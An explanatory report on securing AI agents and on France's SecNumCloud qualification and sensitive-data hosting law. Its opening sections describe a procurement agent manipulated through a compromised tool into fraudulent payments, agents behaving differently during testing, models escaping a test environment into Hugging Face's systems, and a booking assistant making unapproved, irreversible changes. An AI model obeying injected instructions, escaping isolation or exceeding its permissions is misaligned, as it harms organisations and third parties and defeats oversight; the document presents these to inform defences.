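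Finally, organisations should deploy agents gradually, starting with a narrow task and limited access, perhaps in a sandbox, and granting more autonomy only as evaluations justify it. If an agent fails, the organisation reduces its autonomy. The agencies admit that current evaluations are immature and can miss critical security problems, and that agents may behave differently during testing. A good test result is therefore only weak grounds for giving an agent more access.

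For moderately risky actions, the guide also suggests approval by several agents instead of by a person. This is less convincing because, if the agents use the same model, a text that leads one to approve an action wrongly may have the same effect on the others.

### How a procurement agent goes wrong

The guide's best example is an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. The organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to avoid delays, and reviews its permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and sends the agent carefully worded requests through it. The agent changes contracts and approves payments on the attacker's behalf. These actions trigger no alerts, and in the logs they look like a trusted agent's usual work.

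Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its higher ones. The attacker doesn't need access to the financial system because the agent already has it. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies because the usual fixes don't work on them.

Each stage of the attack offers a chance to stop it.

| Stage | Control | What it changes |
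|---|---|---|
| The agent receives broad rights at launch | Least privilege, with regular reviews | An agent that compares offers cannot approve payments |
| Other agents trust whatever it sends | Checks on each message and each requested action | A false "approved" from one agent is not enough for the next |
| The attacker compromises a minor tool | A list of approved tool versions, and isolation of the tool | The agent refuses an altered version, or the tool can reach very little |
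| The tool sends malicious requests | Validation of the tool's replies, and a permission check at each call | The system rejects requests that the tool has no reason to make |
| The agent tries to pay or change a contract | Approval by a person, then a temporary credential | No money moves until someone has confirmed the supplier and the amount |
| The logs look normal | Separate identities, and logs that agents cannot edit | Investigators can trace the payment back to the tool |

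Some of these controls are weaker than they sound. A cryptographic identity, for example, doesn't prevent this fraud, because the procurement agent really did send the payment order, using its own key, which nobody had stolen. The identity proves which agent sent the order, which helps investigators afterwards and lets the organisation cut off that agent without stopping the others.

A permission check at each call can fail for the same reason. If the rule is "the procurement agent may approve payments up to €50,000", a fraudulent payment of €40,000 passes. The check helps only if it also verifies who started the request. A better rule is "the agent may approve this payment because a named purchasing officer ordered the goods", since a compromised scheduling tool can't satisfy it.

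The approved list of tools also leaves a gap, because a malicious version can come from the official source, as it did in the LiteLLM attack. A component inventory would only help the organisation find it later. The two most dependable controls are keeping the right to pay away from the agent that reads suppliers' messages and having a person release the money. An organisation with time for only two of the six controls should choose these.

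### Does the advice fit how people use agents?

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet they open the same guide by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". Most of their detailed controls, such as temporary credentials for privileged actions, would be unnecessary if everyone followed the advice. The agencies presumably expect that many organisations won't follow it, and those organisations will probably find the controls more useful than the restriction.

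Even a low-risk task can go wrong, which is another weakness of the restriction. In August 2026, Australia's cyber security agency commented on an AI assistant that someone had asked to book gym classes. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The agency cited the case as an example of the behaviour risks in the May guidance and repeated its advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks.

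Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, but the agent caused harm because of what it could reach while doing it. The user had no right to remove another customer from the list, so could not give that right to an agent. The gym's software should have refused the request, whoever sent it. The agency's advice that online services should expect agents that find and exploit weaknesses quickly fits this case better than the advice to users. For an organisation's own agents, ANSSI's R9 has a better starting point than the six agencies' restriction, because R9 classifies the action rather than the task.

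Isolation can also fail. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI test in which models looking for the solution to a hacking benchmark left their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had deliberately left off its usual safeguards for the test. A simple mistake, such as a misconfigured firewall, could also leave an agent connected to the internet.

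A network diagram is therefore not enough evidence of isolation for R28. Before an agent goes into service, someone should log in to its environment and try to reach the internet and neighbouring systems from there. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Britain's NCSC also urged sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls for agents.

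All the agencies ultimately rely on human approval, but none of their guides gives figures for how often reviewers catch a bad action. If an agent asks for 150 approvals a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, the reviewer needs five hours. Someone with other work to do will probably start approving requests without checking them after the first week. The six agencies recognise that agents can outpace human monitoring, and they recommend sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they don't discuss what happens when reviewers approve actions out of habit.

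An organisation can keep approvals meaningful by asking for few of them. The ministry's assistant could search documents and save drafts without approval, since an employee can easily discard a bad draft. Payments, messages to outsiders and changes to access rights would need approval. The approval screen should take the recipient, the amount and the full text directly from the payment or mail system, because an agent that has followed instructions in a malicious email may also write a misleading summary of its planned action. The ministry could also occasionally add a harmless fake request to the queue, such as a payment to a supplier that doesn't exist. If reviewers approve it, the ministry can't rely on their approval and should remove the agent's right to make payments until it has fixed the process.

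## What does France's SecNumCloud qualification check?

R14 of ANSSI's guide recommends SecNumCloud qualification for certain AI deployments in a public cloud. ANSSI sets out the requirements in *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022). The first version that ANSSI applied dates from December 2016. The current one, version 3.2 of 8 March 2022, mainly added protection against non-European law. A government order made version 3.2 compulsory in August 2026 for the French state's most sensitive data, according to Boero's *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* (2026). The version was still in use on 1 December 2026, when the telecoms company Free Pro announced a qualification under it (Le Monde Informatique, *Free Pro décroche SecNumCloud 3.2 pour son cloud privé*, 2026).

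ANSSI chose a central scheme because individual contracts had not worked well. Providers mostly sell cloud services as fixed packages, so a single customer has little chance of negotiating better security. Regular audits by every customer are also hard to arrange. With a qualification, one set of auditors checks the service and all its customers can rely on the result.

### Which services can qualify

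The scheme covers four types of service, which differ in how much the provider runs.

| Type | What the customer rents | What the ministry would still run |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (IaaS) | Computing power, memory and storage | The operating system, the model and the whole assistant |
| Containers (CaaS) | Tools for running containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs | The assistant's code and libraries |
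| Platform (PaaS) | A ready environment with servers, an operating system and often a database | The assistant itself |
| Software (SaaS) | A finished application | A few settings |

A data centre can't qualify on its own, because providing a building with power and cooling isn't one of these four services. The auditors may still inspect it. A cloud provider has to list every outside company that contributes to its service, including the air-conditioning supplier, and its contracts must let the assessment body check that those companies meet the requirements.

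A company can't qualify as a whole either. ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank, already counted OVHcloud among four certified companies. But OVHcloud's public cloud offer, SNC Cloud Platform, qualified only in 2026, as LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud* (2026) reported on 1 September. A provider with one qualified service may also sell unqualified ones, as long as it doesn't claim the qualification for them. ANSSI therefore tells customers to pick a name from its catalogue and also make sure the contract states that the particular service is qualified.

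A service doesn't inherit the qualification of the infrastructure it runs on. NumSpot (2023) described its cloud as running on Outscale infrastructure that had already qualified. NumSpot still had to obtain its own qualification, which LeMagIT reported. By the same logic, running on a qualified cloud would not make the ministry's assistant a "SecNumCloud assistant".

### The technical requirements

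ANSSI explains in its advice on hosting sensitive systems that cloud hosts attract attackers because they concentrate many customers' data and use shared virtualisation and administration software. Many of SecNumCloud's technical requirements are meant to keep one break-in from exposing every customer.

A provider must separate its customers from each other, and the cloud service from its own office network. If someone in the provider's accounts department opens a malicious attachment, the attacker should not be able to move from that computer to the ministry's files. The provider must also assess what would happen if the separation failed, or if it handed storage to a new customer without fully erasing it. ANSSI does not require separate hardware for each customer, but warns that virtualisation is not equivalent to physical separation. A ministry that wants the dedicated GPUs R16 recommends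 would have to ask for them.

The provider's administrators must use computers reserved for administration and log in with strong multi-factor authentication. Their administration interfaces must be unreachable from any public network and separate from those that customers use. A thief with an administrator's password would also need the second factor and a way into a closed network. Production must be physically separate from development and testing, a separation that Campus Cyber's members could not afford for their own AI systems.

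The provider must encrypt stored data so that no one can recover it from a stolen disk or from reassigned storage. For platforms and finished software, ANSSI suggests encrypting within the application, with at least one key per customer. The provider must keep the keys in a secure software or hardware container, or on a separate medium.

This encryption does not stop the provider from reading the data, because the provider holds the keys. ANSSI admits that the scheme offers no strong technical guarantee against access by the provider, only contractual commitments. Customers who want a technical guarantee have to add encryption that they control themselves. That works well for the ministry's backups but helps much less with the assistant's document database, because the system has to decrypt a file before the model can read it.

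Providers must keep security logs for at least six months and copy them to a central server on a different physical machine, so that an intruder who takes over one server can delete its local log but not the copy. Staff must acknowledge alarms at least once a day, and customers can ask for every event that concerns them. On rented infrastructure, these logs mostly cover logins, access-rights changes and failures. The ministry would still need its own record of questions and answers under R29.

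The provider must tell customers about incidents without delay and advise them on how to limit the damage. Customers can choose how serious an incident has to be before the provider notifies them. ANSSI gives no deadline in hours, so a ministry that needs one should put it in the contract.

Everyone who helps run the service undergoes a background check. The checks are stricter for people who can raise their own privileges, switch off logging or act without leaving a trace. A support technician who needs to see a customer's data must first get that customer's explicit consent, and loses access once the problem is solved. If the technician connects from outside the EU, a colleague who has passed the stricter check must supervise the session live and be able to block any action.

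The provider must hold subcontractors to at least its own level of security, keep a list of those who can access data, and warn customers of changes. At the end of the contract, customers can take back all their data, including what the service generated from it, in a documented format or through a documented interface. The provider must then erase everything, after giving 21 days' notice. If the service loses its qualification, customers may leave without penalty, which matters a lot to a public body that can only use a qualified host.

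Some of these rules are easier to audit than others. Two auditors would agree on whether a provider keeps logs for six months, but they could easily disagree on whether separation between customers is "appropriate", ANSSI's term. The result therefore depends partly on how thorough the assessor is.

### How American law can reach data in Europe

If the ministry stored its files with an American company on servers near Paris, two American laws could still give the US government access to those files.

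The CLOUD Act of 2018 mostly concerns criminal investigations. It applies to communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction, and covers data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are. A request for the ministry's files could go like this:

1. American investigators persuade a US judge to issue a warrant for the contents of an account.
2. They serve it on the provider in the United States.
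3. The provider retrieves the files from its servers in France and hands them over, unless it challenges the warrant in court and wins.

No French judge takes part. Without the Act, investigators would normally have to ask the French authorities for help under a treaty. The ministry may not find out, since a US court can order the provider to keep the request secret.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress renews for a few years at a time, lets US intelligence agencies target non-Americans outside the United States to collect foreign intelligence. A special court reviews the programme's general rules each year but does not approve each target. The government then sends providers secret directives to supply the data. A French official who works on trade policy is a much more plausible target under Section 702 than under the CLOUD Act, because Section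 702 doesn't require suspicion of a crime.

In its 2020 *Schrems II* ruling, the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on transfers of personal data to the United States, partly because of section 702. Digital Policy Alert's *Published updated SecNumCloud repository of requirements for cloud service providers* links version 3.2 to that ruling. ANSSI's requirements refer to non-EU law in general, without naming either American law, so they apply equally to a Chinese or British owner.

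### How the criteria respond

Storing data in Europe is not enough, because both laws depend on who controls the data. ANSSI therefore combines several conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The provider stores and processes data, and administers the service, within the EU | A foreign state seizes a server on its own territory |
| Seat | The registered office, central administration and main establishment are in an EU member state | A foreign court gives orders to the provider as a company of its own country |
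| Ownership | Investors from outside the EU stay below set limits | A foreign parent company makes the provider hand over data |
| Outside access | A supplier based or controlled outside the EU has no technical means of obtaining the data | A foreign court orders the supplier to hand it over |
| Autonomy | The provider can keep the service running without any one supplier, unless that supplier is qualified too | A foreign government cuts off the service |

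The location rule requires data to be kept in the EU, but not necessarily in France. It also covers technical data, such as logs and lists of administrators, which a foreign intelligence service could use to learn who works on what.

#### The ownership limits

No single shareholder based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the provider's capital or voting rights, and all such shareholders together may not hold more than 39%. Here are two invented companies:

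| Shareholder | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| American technology firm | 20% | 22% |
| Japanese fund | 15% | – |
| Swiss fund | – | 12% |
| British pension fund | – | 8% |
| French investors | 65% | 58% |
| Total from outside the EU | 35% | 42% |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

Company B fails even though French investors own most of it and no non-EU shareholder owns more than 24%. If the Swiss fund sold 3 points to a German bank, the non-EU total would fall to 39% and the company would pass.

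Company A would fail if the American firm had a right of veto or could appoint most of the board, however small its stake. Indirect holdings count too, so the firm couldn't avoid the limit by buying its shares through a French subsidiary. For a publicly listed company, ANSSI counts only shareholders who must declare their stakes under French law, a requirement that starts at 5%, so thousands of small American investors would not disqualify it.

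ANSSI doesn't explain how it chose these numbers. It probably chose 39% because French company law can presume that a shareholder with more than 40% of the votes controls a company.

In 2021, ITIF attacked the draft of these rules as protectionism that rests on fear of the CLOUD Act and has no legal basis in European privacy or cybersecurity law. ITIF is right that the limits exclude American companies however good their security is. But the limits address a different problem, because better security can't stop a provider that runs the machines from handing over data when a US warrant requires it.

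A better criticism is that ownership is only a rough guide to jurisdiction. The ownership rules allow a French company to have a large business in the United States, and an American court could also give that company orders. ANSSI seems aware of this, since it requires providers to list the remaining risks from non-European laws and share their assessment with customers who ask. LSTI, a company that ANSSI authorises to assess cloud providers, advertises "legal immunity" from such laws, which is more than the requirements guarantee. The ministry should ask for the risk assessment before it signs a contract.

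### American software under French control

Google could not get this qualification itself, but its software can run inside a qualified service. S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence and electronics group Thales, offers a cloud that uses Google's technology. In 2025 ANSSI qualified the "Cloud de confiance S3NS" as an infrastructure, container and platform service. ANSSI lists Thales Cloud Sécurisé as the supplier in its decision.

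Under the rules, Google counts as an outside supplier and must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. Thales's side therefore has to run the machines. The difficult part is updates, because new code from Google keeps arriving and could in theory open a way in. ANSSI's requirements lead to roughly this procedure:

1. S3NS receives Google's new version on special equipment, in a zone isolated from the rest of the cloud.
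2. It checks that the update is authentic and harmless, and removes anything that isn't.
3. It tries out the update in a test environment.
4. It installs the update on the live service.

Information leaving the cloud, such as logs for investigating a fault, must go through a similar zone, where S3NS can remove customers' data.

Digital signatures make it easy to check that code is authentic, but checking that it is harmless is far harder because nobody can read all the software in a modern cloud closely enough to rule out a hidden flaw. The checks on outgoing data are probably more valuable, since a hidden flaw is less useful to a spy if the data can't get out.

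S3NS would also have to keep operating if the US government banned Google from supplying it. The autonomy rules require a provider to be able to continue with its own skills or with help from at least two other companies. ANSSI doesn't say for how long. Existing software would keep running after a ban, but it would become riskier over time without Google's security fixes.

Orange and Capgemini have applied for the same qualification for Bleu, which is to offer Microsoft's services in a similar way, according to ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering*.

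### From application to decision

A provider deals with two bodies. ANSSI accepts the application and takes the final decision, and an independent assessment body does the audit in between. LSTI describes four milestones:

- **M0, application.** ANSSI looks at how mature the service is, what exactly the provider wants to qualify, and whether it meets the sovereignty criteria.
- **M1, audit plan.** The assessors and the provider agree on what to test and when, and ANSSI approves the plan.
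- **M2, audit.** The assessors read the provider's policies and procedures, visit its data centres and operations rooms, and carry out penetration tests.
- **M3, decision.** The assessors present their report to ANSSI, which grants or refuses the qualification once it has seen how the provider fixed any faults.

Before the assessment, the provider also has to pay for an initial review by a PASSI-qualified security auditor.

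Assessors use a grid that lists the minimum checks for each requirement. Applicants used to see it only after M0, and the detail of the checks may have surprised some of them. ANSSI has since published the grid, according to LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, so providers can now test themselves before applying. LSTI had to spend more time on audits when it switched from its own grid to ANSSI's.

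Several bodies can do the assessment. AFNOR, for example, assessed the payments company Worldline's infrastructure service, which ANSSI qualified. That qualification depends on conditions of use set out in an annex. Customers should read them, because ANSSI no longer backs a service used outside its conditions.

A qualification lasts at most three years before the provider has to renew it, with a surveillance audit every year. The provider must also run its own audit programme, including one audit a year by a PASSI firm. A major change to the service requires another independent review. Customers can complain to ANSSI, which may suspend the qualification, withdraw it or reduce its scope.

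Qualification is slow. Free Pro needed more than two years of work and investment. Cloud Temple, which has several qualified services, calls the process long and costly but gives no figure. A small company that sells one good AI tool may therefore decide that qualification isn't worth it, and some useful products will never appear in the catalogue.

Buyers will also come across services described as "in the process of qualification". ANSSI lists a service this way only after accepting its application without reservation. This is the first milestone, and the audit may not have started. The "Cloud Security Pass" offered by LNE, another assessment body, can also mislead buyers. LNE states in a footnote that the pass neither proves compliance with all of SecNumCloud nor replaces the qualification.

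### How it differs from ISO 27001

Many cloud companies advertise a certificate for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. SecNumCloud builds on that standard and copies the structure of its annex, but ANSSI says the two are not equivalent.

ISO 27001 certification checks whether a company manages its risks in an orderly way. The company analyses its own risks, chooses controls to match and must justify the ones it leaves out. Two certified hosts can therefore offer very different levels of protection. One might keep logs for a month and the other for a year, and both could pass if their reasons were sound. For SecNumCloud, ANSSI requires hosts to keep logs for at least six months.

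| | ISO 27001 | SecNumCloud |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A company's system for managing security | A named cloud service |
| Controls | Chosen by the company after a risk analysis | Fixed by ANSSI, with more added where risks require |
| Foreign ownership and law | No limits on ownership | Limits on seat, ownership and outside access |
| Who decides | A certification body | ANSSI, after an assessment body's audit |
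| Duration | Three years, with yearly audits | At most three years, with yearly audits |

LSTI counts more than 300 requirements on top of the ISO standard. These requirements are mandatory, which matters more than their number. An ISO certificate is probably enough for the ministry's canteen assistant, but it provides very little information about whether a foreign government could obtain the salary memo.

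SecNumCloud also has an upper limit on how sensitive the data can be. ANSSI designed it for data where an incident would have a "significant" consequence for the customer. Qualification does not authorise a provider to hold classified defence information, and *Diffusion Restreinte* and health data come with further legal requirements.

### Which services have it

In 2021 ITIF counted four certified companies: Outscale, OVHcloud, Oodrive and Worldline. The choice is now much wider. ANSSI qualified Cloud Temple's infrastructure in 2025 and decided separately on its platform. Finished software can also qualify, as Wimi's suite of collaboration tools did (Wimi, 2026). *Ecritel décroche la qualification SecNumCloud de l'ANSSI* (Boero, 2026) reports on a backup service that its provider calls the first of its kind.

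| Service | Type | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Outscale | Infrastructure | 2023 |
| Worldline Cloud Secured Services | Infrastructure | 2025 |
| Cloud Temple, Secure Temple | Infrastructure | 2025 |
| Cloud Temple, OpenShift | Platform | 2025 |
| Cloud de confiance S3NS | Infrastructure, containers and platform | 2025 |
| Wimi | Finished software | 18 May 2026 |
| OVHcloud, SNC Cloud Platform | Public cloud | Reported 1 September 2026 |
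| Numspot | Infrastructure | Reported 1 September 2026 |
| Ecritel | Private cloud and backup | Reported 28 September 2026 |
| Free Pro, Dedicated Secure Cloud | Private cloud | Announced 1 December 2026 |

The table omits some qualified services, such as Orange's Cloud Avenue SecNum. Before signing, buyers should look up the exact service in ANSSI's current catalogue and check when its qualification expires. An old copy is not enough, because the 19 June 2025 edition of ANSSI's *Catalogue produits et services qualifiés agréés certifiés* (2025) predates half of the entries above.

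## When must French sensitive data and AI systems be hosted on a qualified cloud?

For most organisations in France, using a SecNumCloud-qualified host is recommended but not required. The law requires it when the state, or one of a limited list of bodies attached to it, entrusts particularly sensitive data to a private cloud provider. This rule applies whether or not the software uses AI, so the same test applies to a ministry's chatbot and its case-management program.

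### What ANSSI advises

Besides its general advice on trusted hosting in R11, ANSSI has a more specific recommendation for the public cloud. In R14, it recommends a SecNumCloud service if at least one of these conditions is true:

- the system handles sensitive data;
- the system has a critical effect on the organisation's business;
- the organisation can't trust the system's users.

Any chatbot on a public website meets the last condition, even one that only gives a swimming pool's opening hours, so R14 is broader than it looks.

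ANSSI's *Recommendations on Hosting Sensitive Information Systems in the Cloud*, from September 2024, covers all kinds of software and several kinds of cloud. A private cloud has hardware reserved for one customer, a community cloud serves a group with shared interests, and an internal cloud serves only the organisation that set it up. ANSSI matches these kinds of cloud to four types of system. The document does not cover classified information, which has its own rules.

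| Type of system | Hosting that ANSSI prefers | What else it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with *Diffusion Restreinte* information | An internal or non-commercial community cloud, or a qualified private cloud | Other qualified commercial clouds, after a thorough risk analysis |
| Sensitive state systems under the "cloud au centre" policy | Any qualified cloud | Nothing |
| Sensitive systems of critical infrastructure and essential services | Any qualified cloud | No alternative named |
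| Systems of vital importance, whose failure could endanger the population | A qualified internal, non-commercial community or private cloud | Other qualified commercial clouds, after a thorough risk analysis |

In the first and last rows, ANSSI prefers internal and private clouds because of the risk of hacking, not because of foreign law. Dedicated hardware makes it harder for an attacker who has broken into one customer's environment to reach another's.

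Only the second row is worded as an obligation, and ANSSI goes further than the law there by including clouds that a ministry runs for itself. In March 2026, the government described the duty more narrowly in its reply to the deputy Duby-Muller's question, *Choix d'un cloud souverain pour les entreprises publiques stratégiques*, saying that it applies when state bodies choose to outsource the hosting and processing of particularly sensitive data. The duty therefore doesn't cover a ministry that runs the model, the document database and the logs on its own servers, though the ministry then has to provide all the security itself.

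### How the advice became law

The duty began as rule R9 of the Prime Minister's "cloud au centre" circular to state administrations, dated 5 July 2021. This is a different rule from R9 in ANSSI's AI guide. In the circular, the Prime Minister told administrations to use the cloud for new digital products and major updates, and set fifteen rules for doing so.

Latombe (2026), in *Sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the National Assembly's law committee, traces how R9 changed. The 2021 version required a system in a commercial cloud to have a SecNumCloud host, or a European equivalent, if it handled particularly sensitive data, such as citizens' personal data, economic data about companies or applications concerning civil servants. Read literally, that covered most of a ministry's work. The revision of 31 May 2023 added a second condition, about the harm a breach could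 cause.

Parliament put the revised rule in article 31 of the SREN law of 21 May 2024, a broad statute on digital services. The law gave the government six months to issue a decree setting out the details, but the government took almost 23. European procedure accounts for only a small part of the delay. France sent a draft to the European Commission in January 2025, and the period for objections ended that April with none raised.

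The Prime Minister signed Decree 2026-272 on 14 April 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services* (2026), ANSSI must set security requirements in ten areas, including staff, encryption, data location and the use of French. Hosts prove compliance through a qualification from ANSSI or an equivalent certification from the EU or the European Economic Area (EEA). France's notification of the draft, published by the European Commission as *Projet de décret relatif à la protection des données stratégiques et sensibles* (2025), had already named SecNumCloud as the set of requirements to use.

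### Which data the duty covers

Data has to meet two conditions before article 31 applies. First, it must be of "particular sensitivity", which it can be in either of two ways:

- the law protects it as a secret, such as medical records, private life, trade secrets or the government's deliberations;
- the state needs it for an essential task, such as national security, public order or the protection of health and life.

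Second, a breach of the data must be able to harm public order, public safety, people's health or lives, or the protection of intellectual property.

Much confidential material meets the first condition but not the second. The law protects the ministry's memo on senior salaries, for example, because it concerns people's private lives, but publishing it would embarrass a few officials without endangering anyone. The ministry could therefore put the memo with an ordinary cloud provider without breaching article 31, although R14 would still advise against it. A list of undercover police officers' home addresses would easily meet both conditions.

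Many cases are less clear. A leak of one citizen's tax debt file would not normally threaten anyone's health, but a lawyer could argue that a leak of millions of such files would threaten public order. DINUM, the state's digital department, published a guide with examples in February 2026, which should make ministries' answers more consistent.

Article 31 applies to the whole application if the application processes any such data. This matters for AI assistants because a RAG system is most useful when it can search everything. If a ministry indexes 200,000 routine letters and 50 police addresses together, the entire assistant needs a qualified host. It may be cheaper to leave the addresses out or to build a second, smaller assistant for the few people entitled to see them.

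### Who has to comply

Article 31 names four groups:

- the state's own administrations;
- its operators, which are public bodies such as universities that carry out state policy (431 of them in the budget for 2026);
- certain public interest groups, which are partnerships between public bodies and others;
- the national health data platform.

The decree lists six public interest groups, including the digital health agency, the centre that gives researchers secure access to data, and the register of applications for social housing. The draft had listed ten. The government kept five of those, added one, and dropped the other five, including the group responsible for high-activity radioactive sources.

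State-owned companies are not on the list as such. Duby-Muller had asked the government about them because several operators of vital importance were moving to mainly American clouds. The government described the rules for administrations and their operators but announced no obligation for the companies. ANSSI's recommendation for critical infrastructure therefore covers a state-owned power company, but article 31 does not bind it unless it also counts as an operator of the state. This is odd, since a breach there could do more damage than one at most universities.

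### Two kinds of exemption

A covered body can ask for an exemption only for a project that it had already started when article 31 took effect. The length depends on whether a suitable host exists:

- If an acceptable, compliant service is available in France, the exemption can last up to 18 months from the date when it became available.
- If there is no such service, the exemption lasts one year, and the body can apply again.

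The minister in charge of the project grants the exemption, the Prime Minister must approve it, and the government must publish it with reasons.

Much depends on what counts as "acceptable". The 2023 circular defined an acceptable service as one whose drawbacks the administration could tolerate or offset. Premier ministre's *Projet de décret relatif à la protection des données stratégiques et sensibles*, the January 2025 draft, proposed judging a service on its price, its security, its exit terms, how much control the customer would keep and whether it met the administration's needs. With criteria like these, a ministry could argue each year that qualified hosts were too expensive or had too few GPUs for its AI system.

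The duty to publish reasons is a useful check on that argument, because a ministry that claimed to have found no acceptable provider would have to explain why it had ruled them all out. The number of providers also makes the argument harder to sustain. Latombe counted 11 with a qualified service in February 2026 and another 14 applications under way.

### What the state buys

Two months before the decree, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu's circular of 5 February 2026 on digital procurement repeated the requirement to use SecNumCloud for particularly sensitive data. It also made digital sovereignty the second priority in purchasing decisions, after operational performance. *The Lecornu Circular Of 5 February 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Delsol Avocats, lists the circular's three elements of sovereignty: immunity from non-European laws with extraterritorial reach, the ability to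 replace a digital component, and French or European control over key technologies.

Spending figures suggest that the earlier instructions had a limited effect. In its reply to Duby-Muller, the government reported cloud purchases through UGAP, the main public purchasing body:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All cloud purchases | €52 million | €84 million |
| SecNumCloud-qualified services | €20 million | €22 million |
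| Qualified share | 38% | 26% |

Purchases grew by €32 million, but only €2 million of the increase went to qualified services. These figures don't prove that anyone broke the rules, because they include purchases for data that needs no special host, and buyers can also contract outside UGAP. But by 2025 the rule had been in a circular for four years and in a law for one, so the qualified share should have risen if ministries had been moving their sensitive systems quickly. The 2026 figures will be a better test because they will be the first to include purchases made after the decree.

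### Health data has a second set of rules

France has a separate certification for companies that host health data, HDS (*hébergeur de données de santé*), which buyers can easily confuse with SecNumCloud. The HDS requirement depends on the type of data, so a private clinic's host needs the certification too. The duty to use SecNumCloud also depends on who holds the data.

A decree of 24 March 2026 tightened the HDS rules. Hosts must now store health data within the EEA. Under the GDPR, they may still transfer it elsewhere, or let someone outside the EEA connect to it, if the European Commission has found the other country's protection adequate or the host provides safeguards. AP-HP's *Décret n° 2026-209 du 24 mars 2026* (2026), a note by the legal department of the Paris public hospitals, also describes new transparency duties. The contract must name the non-European laws that could force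 the host to give access, the measures against them and the risks that remain. The host must also publish an up-to-date map of its transfers, remote connections and risks of foreign access. All these provisions had to apply by 26 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-209 amending provisions of public health code* (2026).

A host with an American parent company can hold HDS certification if it stores the data in Europe and discloses the risk. It can't obtain SecNumCloud qualification because of the ownership limits described earlier. A hospital using such a host knows that a US court could reach its patients' records, whereas a SecNumCloud host has removed most of the ways that could happen.

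The February circular requires SecNumCloud for health data held by the bodies in article 31, not for all health data as the title of Delsol Avocats' article suggests. Article 31 doesn't name hospitals, so it applies only to those that fall into one of the four groups. The gap has drawn official criticism. The state has put €75 million into hospitals' data warehouses, which collect patient records for research. Boero (2026) reports in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* that on 26 November 2026 the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, acknowledged progress but regretted that sovereignty was still incomplete.

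### The national health data platform

The best-known test case for these rules is the Plateforme des données de santé, or Health Data Hub. A law of July 2019 created it to make health data, including reimbursement records that cover most of the population, available for research. Microsoft has hosted it since 2019.

The state chose Microsoft without a competitive tender, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters. In March 2021 Anticor, an anti-corruption association, complained to the financial prosecutor, alleging favouritism. A second complaint was that the US government could obtain the data under the CLOUD Act. A deputy's question published by the Assemblée nationale records both complaints, along with an admission by the platform's then director that a move did not seem possible before 2025.

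The CNIL shared the concern about American law and declined to approve a permanent transfer of the full database to the platform, but it did not stop the platform from using Microsoft. Lopez-Liguori, in *Maintien de Microsoft au sein du Health data hub*, criticised the CNIL for endorsing the arrangement in December 2023. Maurel, in *Hébergement des données de santé par Microsoft*, told the Assembly that in March 2025 the CNIL also approved French participation in Darwin EU, a European research programme, with Microsoft hosting data on 10 million people.

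Under this compromise, data on millions of people still went to an American company, and researchers had to work without a platform that had its own copy of the main national database. The platform's operator expects such a copy to speed up access considerably.

By early February 2026, three ministers had to decide whether to leave Microsoft in a single step, according to the teaching case *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026). On 23 April, the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) announced that it had chosen Scaleway, a French provider, after a two-and-a-half-month selection process. It had compared several hosts from UGAP's catalogue against more than 350 technical requirements. No offer covered all its needs, and the platform will have to develop some of the security options with Scaleway.

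Scaleway was not yet qualified either. It had HDS certification and a credible "roadmap toward SecNumCloud qualification", according to Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub*. The platform, which article 31 mentions by name, chose an unqualified host six days after the decree took effect. That may still be lawful, because exemptions are meant for old projects like this one, and a French host on its way to qualification is closer to the law's aim than Microsoft. But qualification could take longer than planned if the technical audit finds faults that take months to fix, and the platform would then need either an exemption or a delay.

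The timetable for moving to a qualified host is tight. Delsol Avocats gives the end of 2026 as the legal deadline. At its general assembly on 7 May, the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) expected to complete the first step, hosting the main database, in late 2026 or early 2027. Later steps will presumably include moving the research projects that still run on Microsoft's cloud.

The platform says it planned for a change of host from the start, and it commissioned a study of how to leave Microsoft in November 2019. It still took more than six years to choose a new host. It says the French and European services available until recently lacked the security features its design depended on. Before building an AI system, an organisation should therefore check that at least one other host offers every feature the system will rely on, as well as securing a contract clause that lets it leave.

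### The bill on local authorities

Article 31 doesn't cover regions, departments or towns, although they hold files on subjects such as child protection and social benefits. A town that excludes American providers on its own initiative risks breaking procurement law, which forbids buyers to reject a supplier because of its nationality. A buyer may require hosting in the EU if security justifies it, but Latombe points out that location alone doesn't protect data from extraterritorial laws, which weakens the security justification.

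A Senate bill would extend the duty. The original version covered every public buyer and all public data, sensitive or not, with no exemptions. The Senate's law committee thought this might break European and international rules against discrimination. Small authorities would also have struggled to apply it, and sovereign services cost noticeably more. The text the Senate adopted on 17 December 2025 instead extends article 31 to local authorities and their larger joint bodies. It leaves out communes with fewer than 30,000 people and *communautés de communes*, which are mostly groupings of smaller communes.

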